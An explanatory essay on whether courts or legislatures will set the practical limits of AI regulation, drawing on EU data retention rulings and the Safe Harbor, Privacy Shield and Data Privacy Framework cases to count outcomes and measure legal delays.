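# Will courts or legislatures settle the limits of AI regulation? The record, the delays and the forecast

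## What does it mean for a court to settle a technology rule?

Judicial review is a court's power to test a law or government decision against a higher law, such as a constitution, and to set it aside. In the United States the higher law is usually the federal Constitution, and the Supreme Court has the last word on its meaning. In Europe, national courts apply national constitutions, and above them is the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a supranational court, meaning its rulings bind states. The CJEU has two parts, the Court of Justice and, below it, the General Court. Courts also make rules without reviewing any statute. When a user sues the maker of a chatbot for harm and no statute deals with chatbots, a judge must still decide who pays, and later judges may follow that decision.

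Legislatures, governments and judges are now working on the same questions about artificial intelligence: what a developer must test or disclose before releasing a system, whose data it may use, and who is responsible when the system causes damage. They rarely finish at the same time, and a rule may change considerably once a second institution has dealt with it.

### The forecast and its rivals

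One forecast is that court rulings, rather than the text legislatures pass, will mainly determine the practical limits of AI regulation, meaning what a developer or user must or may not do once the legal arguments are over. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) argues that American judges and juries are already "defining what responsible AI use looks like", one dispute at a time. The essay draws on *How U.S. Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), a report by two University of Florida students that cites a count of 1,080 AI bills introduced across the country in 2025, most of which never became law. Meanwhile, judges have applied old doctrines of negligence, discrimination and copyright to the new systems. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* extends this forecast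 to presidential action.

This evidence is narrower than the forecast. Most bills on most subjects fail, so the many failed AI bills are weak evidence of how courts will treat the ones that pass. The cases Jamison and Chelle describe mostly show courts deciding questions that legislatures had not addressed. They don't show courts overriding legislatures, which is the other half of the claim.

The forecast could be wrong in three ways. Legislatures may settle the limits, if their statutes take effect and courts either uphold them or never examine them. Governments may settle them through executive orders and decisions aimed at single companies. The US Department of Defense tried something similar when it labelled the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk, but a federal judge quickly blocked it. It is also possible that nobody will settle the limits in time to matter.

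Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that nobody will settle the rules in time. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the docket held more than 1,300 entries, with no trial judgment near. During the first months of 2026, the docket went from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Wilf-Townsend argues that delay favours AI companies, because few judges will forbid a practice once so much money depends on it. Delay can also work against AI, because a hospital unsure of its liability may not adopt a tool. He doesn't think the delay is inevitable, and he urges judges to use their existing powers to speed cases up.

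His argument complicates any simple count of who settled each rule. Suppose that in 2030 a court holds that training on copyrighted text is lawful, largely because whole industries rely on it by then. Years of unregulated practice would have done much to determine that ruling. The only way to account for this is to record how long each ruling took as well as who made it.

### The routes into court

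What a court can do to a rule depends on how the dispute reached it. In an American constitutional challenge, a company or trade group asks a judge to stop officials from enforcing a law, either entirely (a "facial" challenge) or only against its own conduct (an "as-applied" challenge). The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that a facial challenger must ordinarily show that the law has no valid application or no plainly legitimate scope. The test is easier to meet in free-speech cases, where the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional when weighed against the legitimate ones. Even so, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in its *Moody v. NetChoice* decision, which concerned state social-media laws, that it "has made facial challenges hard to win".

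Richard Fallon's *Facial Challenges, Saving Constructions, and Statutory Severability* observes that facial challenges are the norm among the Supreme Court's constitutional cases. They appeal to litigants because a successful as-applied challenge may free one company and leave the law in place for everyone else. One suit challenges Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes it as possibly one of the earliest major cases on the constitutional boundaries of AI.

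The closest European counterpart is the action for annulment under Article 263 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. An applicant asks the CJEU to declare an EU act void on one of four grounds: the institution lacked the power to adopt it, broke an essential procedural requirement, infringed the treaties or a rule of law relating to their application, or misused its powers. The applicant must sue within two months of the act's publication or notification. Member states and the main EU institutions may sue without showing any special interest, but private parties face more obstacles. Kucko (2017), in *Status of Natural or Legal Persons*, identifies two tests for them: a challenge to a legislative act requires "direct and individual concern", while direct concern alone is enough for a regulatory act that needs no further implementing measures. Since its 1963 *Plaumann* judgment,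 the CJEU has read "individual" very narrowly, as a concern that sets the applicant apart from all other persons. An AI developer therefore has little hope of getting the EU's AI Act annulled this way, but it has a much better chance against a decision that the European Commission, the EU's executive, addresses to it.

Private parties who cannot seek annulment may still be able to challenge an EU law through a preliminary ruling, in which the Court of Justice answers a national court's question about the meaning or validity of EU law. *Fundamental rights complaints in the preliminary reference procedure* describes this procedure as having filled the gap in access left by the narrow reading of Article 263. For example, a company resisting a national authority's order may argue before a national judge that the EU law behind the order is invalid. Under Article 267 of the treaty, the judge may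 refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so. This duty has exceptions, and in *Remling* (2026) the Court's Grand Chamber dealt with the reasons a last-instance court must give when it relies on one. Garot (2024), in *Preliminary rulings on validity of European Union acts*, separates questions about validity from questions about interpretation. The Court of Justice can declare a law invalid or interpret it in a way that changes what it requires, and the national court then decides the case.

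National constitutional courts, such as Germany's, test national laws, including those that parliaments pass to carry out EU directives (EU laws that set a goal and leave the means to member states). They have less power over EU law itself. The European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union* reports that the Court of Justice held in 1970 that a conflict with a national constitution cannot affect the validity of an EU measure. It also credits resistance from constitutional courts with pushing the Court of Justice to begin protecting fundamental rights, so these courts have influenced EU law without the formal power to annul it.

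Finally, in an ordinary damages suit, someone claims that a product or decision harmed them and asks for money, without challenging any law. Such a suit can produce a rule if an appeal court explains who owed what to whom, but very often the parties make a deal first. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge let negligence claims against a chatbot developer go forward. Chelle and Ahmad report that the parties then agreed to settle. No other court has to follow that ruling, though other developers may well heed it.

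### Five outcomes that can be counted

A forecast about courts needs outcomes that two people reading the same record would classify alike. Five will do.

| Outcome | What to count | Who fixed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | A final ruling removes the law, or the disputed part of it | The court |
| Blocked for a time | An order suspends the law while the case is still running | Nobody yet |
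| Narrowed by interpretation | The law survives, but a final ruling makes it cover or demand less than its text suggests | The court |
| Upheld | A final ruling rejects the challenge and leaves the duty as written | The legislature |
| Rule made by a court | A ruling that later courts must follow answers a question on which no statute spoke | The court |

Temporary orders are the easiest to misclassify. A judge blocked a Mississippi law on online services that the governor had signed in April 2024. The Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, removed the block a year later because the trial judge had not examined the facts closely enough. The appeals court sent the constitutional question back to the trial judge undecided, so it did not uphold the law.

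Casual accounts probably miss narrowing most often, because the law stays on the books. American judges prefer narrowing a law to striking it down. In *Ayotte*, an abortion case summarised by the NYCLU, a New York civil-liberties group, the Supreme Court said that it tries not to "nullify more of a legislature's work than is necessary" and would rather forbid only the unconstitutional applications.

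The share of technology laws that courts settle depends on which of the five outcomes count as settling and which laws are included. Suppose there are twenty invented technology laws, and eight never reach a court. Of the other twelve, courts uphold five, temporarily block three, narrow two and annul two. If any court ruling counts, courts settled twelve of the twenty, or 60 percent, and the forecast looks right. If only annulment and narrowing count, they settled four of the twenty, or 20 percent, and the forecast looks wrong. By that same narrower definition, someone who studied only the laws that reached court would report four of twelve, or 33 percent.

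The stricter count is the better test. It treats a court as settling a rule only when the court annuls, narrows or makes it, because the limit then differs from what the legislature wrote. When a court upholds a law, the ruling ends the dispute but counts for the legislature. Such a law does owe its security to the judges, and its drafters sometimes trim it beforehand for fear of them. But if every ruling and every law trimmed for fear of one counted for the courts, hardly any record could count against the forecast. Temporary blocks count for neither side, though long ones favour the "nobody in time" view.

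Rules that courts make without a statute need a separate tally. Their denominator would have to be open legal questions instead of laws, and nobody keeps a full list of those questions.

### Four dates

A law's adoption date is when the legislature formally passes it or an executive signs it. Its application date is when its duties begin to bind, and its enforcement date is when an authority can first penalise a breach. Its settlement date is when the highest court likely to hear the matter has ruled on the disputed point, or the dispute has otherwise ended. A lag is the time between any two of these dates, so a figure for "how long the law took" means little unless the reader knows which two dates it covers.

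Suppose an American state passes a law requiring developers to test every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) before release. The governor signs it on 1 March 2027. Developers must start testing on 1 January 2028, and the attorney general can impose fines from 1 July 2028. A developer sues, and the US Supreme Court upholds the law on 1 June 2031. The lag from adoption to application is ten months, to enforcement sixteen months, and to settlement fifty-one months. Whether the state took less than a year or more than four years to regulate frontier models depends on whether the lag is measured to application or to settlement.

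A law can start to apply in stages. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, dates from 19 October 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), it applied generally from 17 February 2024, but some articles applied from November 2022, and the largest platforms could come under it earlier, four months after the European Commission notified them of their status.

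Choosing the settlement date takes the most judgement, especially for laws that nobody has challenged. In the EU, even after the two-month limit has passed, a party to a later case may still argue under Article 277 of the treaty that a general EU act is inapplicable, on the same four grounds.

### Whether a law binds during the challenge

Developers in the EU must generally comply with a rule once it applies, even while a court is reviewing it. Under Article 278 of the treaty, an action before the CJEU does not suspend the act it challenges, although the Court may order suspension. In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the president of the General Court of the European Union explained that judges presume EU acts lawful and suspend them only exceptionally. The applicant must both present a plausible case and show urgency, meaning serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.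 The judge may also weigh the competing interests. Bytedance, TikTok's parent, sought relief from duties under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. It feared having to reveal how it profiles users. The president found that harm hypothetical because the law required the company to publish only an overview, which could leave out business secrets. He refused the request on 9 February 2024, less than four weeks before the duties began.

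Amazon challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act in July 2023 and asked to be excused from publishing a searchable archive of its advertisements. The General Court paused that duty, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice ended the pause on 27 March 2024. According to the Court's press release, *Online advertising* (2024), he accepted that Amazon's argument was serious and that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm without the pause. But he found that suspension might delay the law's aims for several years, and that the interests the EU legislature defended outweighed Amazon's material ones. Amazon had gained about seven months, since its duties would otherwise have begun in late August 2023.

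An American challenger can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law or act while the case is decided. Under the four-part test that a federal appeals court quotes in *National Meat Association v. Brown* (2011), the challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. On paper this test is at least as strict as the European one, because it requires a likely win where the Vice-President asked only for a serious argument. *Short et al v. Brown et al* also repeats the Supreme Court's warning that nobody receives such an order "as of right". But a private party can seek an injunction directly against a statute before it applies. In an extreme case, recorded in *Judge Bolton's Order re Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*,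 a court blocked parts of an Arizona immigration law on 28 July 2010, one day before the law was to take effect.

A legal challenge to a technology law is far from certain to succeed. Trade groups sued over similar social-media laws in Florida and Texas before either took effect. One federal appeals court kept the main provisions of Florida's law blocked, while another refused to block Texas's.

Federal courts' power to issue broad injunctions has also shrunk. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts may not issue injunctions broader than the parties need for complete relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) followed 34 nationwide injunctions against federal policies that predated the ruling and found 14 still in effect a year later. Judges had issued 16 new ones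 in the meantime, and the Court had left open other routes to broad relief, including class actions. Those counts exclude injunctions against state laws. But the Court framed the question as whether courts have the power to block any "executive or legislative policy", so the same limit probably applies to challenges to state AI laws.

Had the EU adopted the invented testing law with the same dates, European developers would normally have had to obey it for the forty-one months between application and settlement. If an American judge blocked the state law in December 2027 and an appeals court lifted the block on 1 December 2029, the developer that sued would have to obey it for only eighteen months before the Supreme Court ruled. If the injunction protected only that developer, its competitors would have to test their models for the full forty-one months. And if the Court struck the law down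 in 2031 instead of upholding it, those competitors would have spent nearly three and a half years complying with an invalid law.

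## How did European courts overturn rules on data retention and data transfers?

Telephone and internet companies in the EU spent years obeying a law that the Court of Justice eventually found invalid. The Data Retention Directive (2006/24) dates from 15 March 2006, after the Madrid train bombings and the attacks on London's transport network. It made providers store records of every customer's communications, but not the content of calls or messages, so that the police could consult them when investigating serious crime. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* lists what the records had to show: the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of each communication, the equipment, and the location of a mobile phone. Each member state chose a retention period between six months and two years. The duties began on 15 September 2007 for telephony, and states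 could delay the internet duties until March 2009.

Ireland brought the first challenge to the Data Retention Directive on 6 July 2006, asking the Court of Justice to annul it. Ireland objected to the directive's legal basis, not to data retention itself. It argued that the directive was a crime-fighting measure, so the EU should have used its criminal-justice powers, which then required every government to agree. The EU had instead used its power to harmonise the internal market, which required only a majority. The court dismissed the action on 10 February 2009. It held that differing national retention laws would have distorted the market, and that the directive regulated what companies stored, leaving police access to national law. The court added that Ireland had not raised fundamental rights and that it was not ruling on them.

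A tally made in February 2009 would therefore have listed the directive as upheld. Five years later, the same court annulled it over the issue Ireland had left out of its challenge.

### The national rulings

On 8 October 2009 Romania's Constitutional Court struck down the country's law implementing the directive. The court objected that continuously storing everyone's data turned the exception to privacy into the rule. That reasoning applied to the directive too, because any Romanian law that faithfully implemented it would have had to require storing everyone's data.

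Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a milder line on 2 March 2010, in a case with about 35,000 complainants, accepting that storing data for six months could be constitutional. But it found that the German law had weak data security, loose limits on how officials could use the records, and too little transparency. The court voided the provisions and told providers to delete what they had stored. On 22 March 2011 the Czech Constitutional Court, answering a petition from 51 members of parliament, annulled the Czech rules, mainly because they were too vague about access. It also doubted whether blanket retention was necessary.

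None of these courts asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid, so each state still had a duty to pass a retention law. The European Commission enforced that duty, taking Germany to court in 2012. In May 2013 the Court of Justice ordered Sweden to pay €3 million for implementing the directive late. It annulled the directive less than eleven months later. Romania passed a second law in 2012, which its Constitutional Court struck down in July 2014. The Czech parliament also passed a replacement in 2012, and the Czech court upheld it in 2019.

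### The 2014 ruling, step by step

The case that ended the directive began soon after Ireland's, in August 2006, when the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland sued the Irish authorities. In 2012 the Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. Austria's Constitutional Court sent a similar question on behalf of more than 11,000 people. The Court of Justice answered both on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

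The Court first asked whether the directive interfered with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. It found that storing the records was one interference and giving officials access to them was another. Together, the records could reveal a person's habits, movements and social circle. The Court called the interference particularly serious because people who knew about the storage might feel under constant surveillance even if no official ever looked at their records.

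Article 52(1) of the Charter allows limits on rights, but a limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be proportionate to a legitimate aim. The judges found that the essence survived, because the stored records excluded the content of communications and the directive contained some rules on data security. They also found that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that stored records could help with it.

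The directive failed on proportionality, at the question of strict necessity. Because the interference was so serious, the Court gave the legislature little discretion and examined the text closely. It found these faults:

- The directive covered everyone who used electronic communications, including people with no link, even a remote one, to serious crime. It made no exception for those with a duty of professional secrecy, such as lawyers.
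- It set no objective limit on which officials could see the data or for what, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.
- It allowed anything from six months to two years of storage without distinguishing between kinds of data or giving criteria for choosing the period.
- Its security rules let providers take cost into account. It did not guarantee the destruction of the data at the end of the period, or require companies to keep the data inside the EU.

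All of this was visible in the text from the day it was adopted, and in 2010 the German court had criticised the national law for several similar gaps.

Statistics played almost no part in these rulings. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that strong quantitative evidence on whether retention works is limited, if it exists at all. For a 2020 study, the Commission's contractors asked law enforcement agencies how often such data had been decisive, and the agencies could not give reliable figures. A 2026 academic study of 11 member states between 2000 and 2019 found lower crime rates after a state introduced retention. The fall appeared only after a year or more and seemed to come from deterrence, with little sign that police were catching more offenders. European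 judges have generally accepted without such numbers that retention can be useful, and the argument has been about whom a law covers and who may access the data.

The Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, had suggested leaving the directive in force while the EU corrected it. The judges allowed no such grace period, and the directive lost its force throughout the EU. EU lawyers say that a preliminary ruling "declares an act invalid" and reserve "annul" for direct actions, but the practical result was the same.

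After the Court of Justice invalidated the Data Retention Directive, each national law implementing it stayed in force until a parliament repealed that law or somebody challenged it. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that in November 2020 the European Parliament was still asking the Commission to take action against states that had failed to repeal theirs.

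### What later rulings forbade and allowed

In the 2014 ruling, the judges listed several faults but did not say whether blanket coverage alone would have been enough to invalidate the law. A government could therefore hope to keep storing everyone's data by tightening the rules on access and security. Britain passed a new retention act in July 2014, and two members of parliament, Tom Watson and David Davis, challenged it. In Sweden, the telecoms company Tele2 stopped storing data straight after the ruling, and the regulator ordered it to start again.

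The Court of Justice ruled on both disputes together in *Tele2/Watson* on 21 December 2016. The governments argued that, with the directive gone, crime-fighting laws were a national matter. The Court disagreed, because an older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, covers national laws that order telecoms companies to store data. That directive protects the confidentiality of communications and allows states to make exceptions, but the Court held that an exception cannot become the rule. A state therefore may not require "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, though it may require targeted retention, for example in an area with a high risk of serious crime.

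Under the classification in the first section, this was narrowing by interpretation. The ePrivacy Directive remained in force, but its exception allowed much less than the governments had read into it.

The Court made more room on 6 October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French and Belgian rules. It allowed states to store everyone's traffic and location data during a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, which the state can extend if the threat continues, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, describe the result as a hierarchy of purposes. Both authors work for digital-rights groups that oppose mass retention, and they write that the Court "started to cave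 in" to governments in 2020. The hierarchy itself is not in dispute. With the change that came in 2024, it looks roughly like this:

| Purpose | What a state may make companies store |
|---|---|
| National security, during a serious threat | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited and renewable period |
| Serious crime | Traffic and location data of targeted people or places; everyone's source IP addresses, for a limited period |
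| Crime in general | Everyone's civil identity data; since 2024, source IP addresses too, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |

The Court loosened its rules in *La Quadrature du Net II* (30 April 2024), a case about a French system for tracing people who share copyrighted files. It had previously treated storing everyone's source IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, as a serious interference that only serious crime or a threat to security could justify. It now held that the interference is not serious if technical arrangements keep the addresses in "watertight" separation from other stored data, so that no one can assemble a picture of a person's private life. On that condition, a state may use the addresses to fight ordinary offences.

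The main legal dispute about retention today is how far this ruling reaches. Mildebrath and González Vidal found that some experts call it a turnaround, others see it as a nuance, and others would limit it to the facts of the case. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who had argued for the change, now wants to extend it. In an opinion of 3 September 2026 on a Belgian law, summarised in the Court of Justice's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he proposes letting states also store everyone's traffic and location data, under strict conditions, if watertight separation prevents anyone from combining the categories of data.

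Szpunar's practical argument is a good one. The current hierarchy forces companies to keep several overlapping sets of data, one for each purpose, and each extra set can be leaked or misused. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, disagrees with him. It maintains that the 2024 reasoning cannot justify the wider storage of traffic and location data because those data reveal so much more. Berthélémy and Lund also point out that the Court has always treated storage itself as an interference, whether or not anyone looks at the data. The judges have yet to rule and are not bound by Szpunar's opinion, but if they adopt his view, very little of the 2016 prohibition will remain for a state that builds the right technical barriers.

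### How governments kept retention alive

Belgium's Constitutional Court has now ruled on three data retention laws. It annulled the first after the 2014 ruling, and several provisions of the second, from 2016, after the 2020 ruling. Five actions challenged the third, from 2022, but the court upheld most of it in 2024, including retention aimed at particular geographical areas. Berthélémy and Lund object that the criteria for these areas cover almost the whole country, and they regret that the Court of Justice will not examine them. The questions before the Court of Justice concern only data that companies keep to deal with fraud and threats to network security. Szpunar thinks the law fails on those questions, partly because it lets the companies themselves decide what to keep and for how long.

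France relies on an exception in the 2020 ruling that allows blanket storage during a serious threat to national security. French authorities consider that such a threat has existed continuously since 1994. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the legal scholar L. M. Landerer, who writes that France is "creatively exploiting" the exception. France's highest administrative court and its Court of Cassation have both accepted the practice. Berthélémy and Lund report that retention on national-security grounds has become permanent in practice in Denmark as well. Italy keeps data the longest, in effect holding traffic data for 72 months for some serious crimes.

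Elsewhere the rulings did change practice. Germany has had no mandatory retention in force since 2010. Its parliament tried again in 2015 with much shorter periods, four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other traffic data. The regulator suspended the duty in June 2017, days before it was due to begin, because a regional court had found it breached EU law. The Court of Justice confirmed that view in September 2022. Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands also have no general retention duty for criminal investigations, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath. Their police rely on data that companies keep for business reasons, or on orders to preserve particular records.

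The German government is now trying a narrower law based on what the Court still allows for IP addresses. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung* in June that the coalition had sent the Bundestag, the German parliament, a bill requiring internet providers to record for three months which customer had which address. In mid-November, Piratenpartei Deutschland was still urging the Bundestag to reject the bill (*Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026). The party prefers "quick freeze", in which companies preserve data only once there is a suspicion.

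The EU still has no new data retention law. In June 2025, the European Commission (2025) promised an impact assessment as a step towards updating the rules. It consulted the public until 12 September (EDRi, *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*). According to a paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU, the assessment was due in the first quarter of 2026, and a proposal might follow by the end of June. Most governments wanted a law within the limits the Court had set, but some wanted to reopen the question of what is proportionate.

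By July 2026 the assessment was still unpublished, and González Vidal and Mildebrath thought a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Ireland took over the Council presidency that month. Its justice minister said in a statement, carried in Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention*, that he was ready to act once the Commission published both documents. More than twelve and a half years after the annulment, the EU has not replaced the directive.

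### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

In the dispute over sending personal data to the United States, by contrast, the Commission has replaced each annulled rule. EU law forbids companies to export personal data unless a legal safeguard covers the transfer. The simplest safeguard is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately. The Commission adopted one for the United States on 26 July 2000. Under this arrangement, Safe Harbor, American companies promised to follow privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could act against those that broke the promise.

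The European Commission's Safe Harbour decision stood for fifteen years. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much data its agencies collected from internet companies. That same month Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. The authority refused to investigate because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

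In *Schrems I*, on 6 October 2015, the Court of Justice held that a national authority must examine a complaint that a country fails to protect transferred data, even if the European Commission has issued a decision finding that country's protection adequate. Only the Court can declare such a decision invalid, and it did so for the Commission's decision on the United States. To be adequate, a country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and the Commission had never established that the United States met this standard. Its decision let American national-security demands override the privacy principles, and it recorded no limits on what data US agencies could collect and no legal remedy for Europeans. The Court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life, and that a law giving individuals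 no legal remedy violates the essence of the right to judicial protection.

The Commission adopted a successor, Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. This time the Commission cited findings on American surveillance law, written assurances from the US government and a new Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. Schrems had meanwhile redirected his complaint at standard contractual clauses, model terms that an exporter and importer of data can sign when there is no adequacy decision. The Irish High Court's questions also covered Privacy Shield.

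In *Schrems II*, on 16 July 2020, the Court upheld the standard contractual clauses and annulled Privacy Shield. This time the Commission had made findings about American law, and the Court disagreed with them. It held that the surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the agencies in an American court. The Ombudsperson was not an adequate substitute, because she reported to the Secretary of State, had no firm protection from dismissal, and could not give the intelligence services binding orders.

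noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, from the campaign group that Schrems founded, attributes both annulments to American surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies. That is a fair summary of 2020. In 2015 the Court's main complaint was that the Commission had not done the checking, which in principle it could have fixed without any change in American law.

### Why the General Court accepted the Data Privacy Framework

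In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order limiting US signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate, and his administration set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from abroad. Despite its name, the court is part of the executive branch, but its decisions bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission relied on these changes when it tried again, adopting the Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023.

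Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, sued for annulment in September, within the two-month limit. The president of the General Court refused him a suspension in October because he had not shown urgency. On 3 September 2025 the General Court dismissed the action. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) contrasts this outcome with the two *Schrems* rulings. The General Court applied the same "essentially equivalent" standard as those rulings but reached the opposite result.

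Latombe argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not an independent tribunal, because the executive had created it without a statute. The General Court assessed its independence by how it operates rather than how it was created. The review court's judges have fixed terms, and the US Attorney General can remove them only for cause. Neither the Attorney General nor the intelligence agencies may interfere with their work. The Ombudsperson had lacked such protections. Latombe also objected that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent body. The General Court answered that *Schrems II* requires at least some judicial review afterwards, not prior approval, and that the Data Protection Review Court provides this review.

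The General Court also judged the framework by the facts of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it. The Commission was responsible for dealing with anything a later president did. It must monitor American law and can suspend, change or withdraw its decision if protection declines.

noyb calls the framework "largely a copy" of the annulled deals. That is roughly true of the duties on companies. It is much less true of the surveillance limits and the complaint body, which were what the Court had objected to. noyb is on firmer ground about durability, because those protections depend on a presidential order that any president can rewrite.

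Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge* dates the appeal, Case C-703/25 P, to 31 October 2025. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the case was still awaiting judgment on 19 November 2026. By then, more than 3,700 organisations had signed up to the Data Privacy Framework.

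After the General Court ruled, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The Charter requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. noyb, which counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision, concludes that the entire structure has collapsed. The European Data Protection Board asked the Commission in July to review the framework. At a conference in November, Duball reports, an American official replied that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access.

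Her distinction fits the earlier cases, since surveillance was the decisive issue in both annulments. But it doesn't resolve the independence argument, which the Court has never had to decide for an American regulator. The framework stays valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it.

### The dates compared

The table gives lags in whole months. "First challenge" means the first formal complaint or suit against the rule or conduct under it, whether or not it succeeded. For Privacy Shield, that was Digital Rights Ireland's annulment action, which the General Court rejected as inadmissible in 2017.

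| Rule | Adoption | First challenge | Ruling | Replacement | Adoption to challenge | Adoption to ruling | Ruling to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Retention Directive | 15 March 2006 | 6 July 2006 | 8 April 2014, annulled | None by December 2026 | 4 | 97 | 152 so far |
| Safe Harbor | 26 July 2000 | 25 June 2013 | 6 October 2015, annulled | 12 July 2016 | 155 | 182 | 9 |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 September 2016 | 16 July 2020, annulled | 10 July 2023 | 2 | 48 | 36 |
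| Data Privacy Framework | 10 July 2023 | 6 September 2023 | 3 September 2025, upheld; appeal pending | Not needed so far | 2 | 26, not yet final | None |

Safe Harbor's 182 months are a poor measure of how fast courts work, because nobody complained for the first 155. The ruling came 27 months after the complaint. The Data Retention Directive took longer to overturn once challenged. Opponents challenged it within four months of its adoption, but it still bound companies for more than six and a half years after its first duties began.

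### What kind of evidence the transfer cases are

The three annulments in the four rows support the forecast that courts will decide less strongly than they appear to, because two of them, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, were of Commission decisions that no legislature had voted for. The Commission adopted both under a power granted by EU legislation, which required the other country's protection to be adequate. The Court read that requirement in the light of the Charter and annulled the decisions because they did not meet it. It left the legislature's requirement in place.

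In the *Schrems* rulings, the Court overruled an executive, the Commission, whereas the European Parliament and the governments in the Council had passed the Data Retention Directive together. The directive is therefore the closer precedent for a statute such as the EU's AI Act, and the *Schrems* rulings are more relevant to measures that the Commission takes under a statute. Leaving aside the Commission's decisions, the Court annulled one piece of EU legislation and narrowed another, the ePrivacy Directive. A larger number of national laws met with mixed results in court, including Czech and Belgian ones that constitutional courts upheld in whole or in large part.

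### A settled question or a cycle?

When the Court settled the issue of data retention depends on how one frames the question. On 8 April 2014, it ruled that the EU could not make companies keep everybody's traffic data for up to two years under its 2006 rules. The Court has never reversed that ruling, and EU legislators have not tried to restore the duty. In 2016, 2020, 2022 and 2024, the Court ruled on whether a member state could do something similar on its own, with somewhat different results, and a Belgian case is pending.

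The Court's answers changed in large part because governments kept passing retention laws and sending lawyers to Luxembourg. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a French Senate report finding that some 20 member states had submitted observations in the Court's most important retention cases. Berthélémy and Lund say that Szpunar called for a more "pragmatic" approach in the 2024 case partly because member states were refusing to apply the existing one. The Court set the terms on which governments had to defend retention, and the governments then got some of those terms changed. It would therefore overstate the Court's role to say that it settled the limits. Still, a legislature that wants a blanket retention duty for fighting crime has to work around the Court's rulings, and five countries no longer have a general duty.

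The transfer rulings had a smaller effect on what companies could do. Between 26 July 2000 and early December 2026, an adequacy decision for the United States was in force about 86 percent of the time. During the two gaps, totaling 45 months, companies mostly relied on standard contractual clauses. This required more legal work, and after 2020 companies had to check whether the clauses gave real protection in each case, but the data largely kept moving. The rulings probably had more effect on the US government, which limited its surveillance and built a complaint system largely to get a new adequacy decision from the European Commission.

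A win for the Commission in *Latombe* might not end the dispute over data transfers. Schrems's lawyers are drafting a new complaint that would rely on *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court of Justice said in *Schrems I* that a review of an adequacy decision must also take account of events after its adoption, so a case that reaches it through a national court could raise matters the General Court left out. The complaint behind *Schrems I* took 27 months to produce a ruling, and the one behind *Schrems II* took 55, counted from its reformulation in December 2015. If Schrems files in January 2027 and the case moves at a pace between those two, the Court will rule between April 2029 and August 2031.

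## Who decided what online platforms are liable for?

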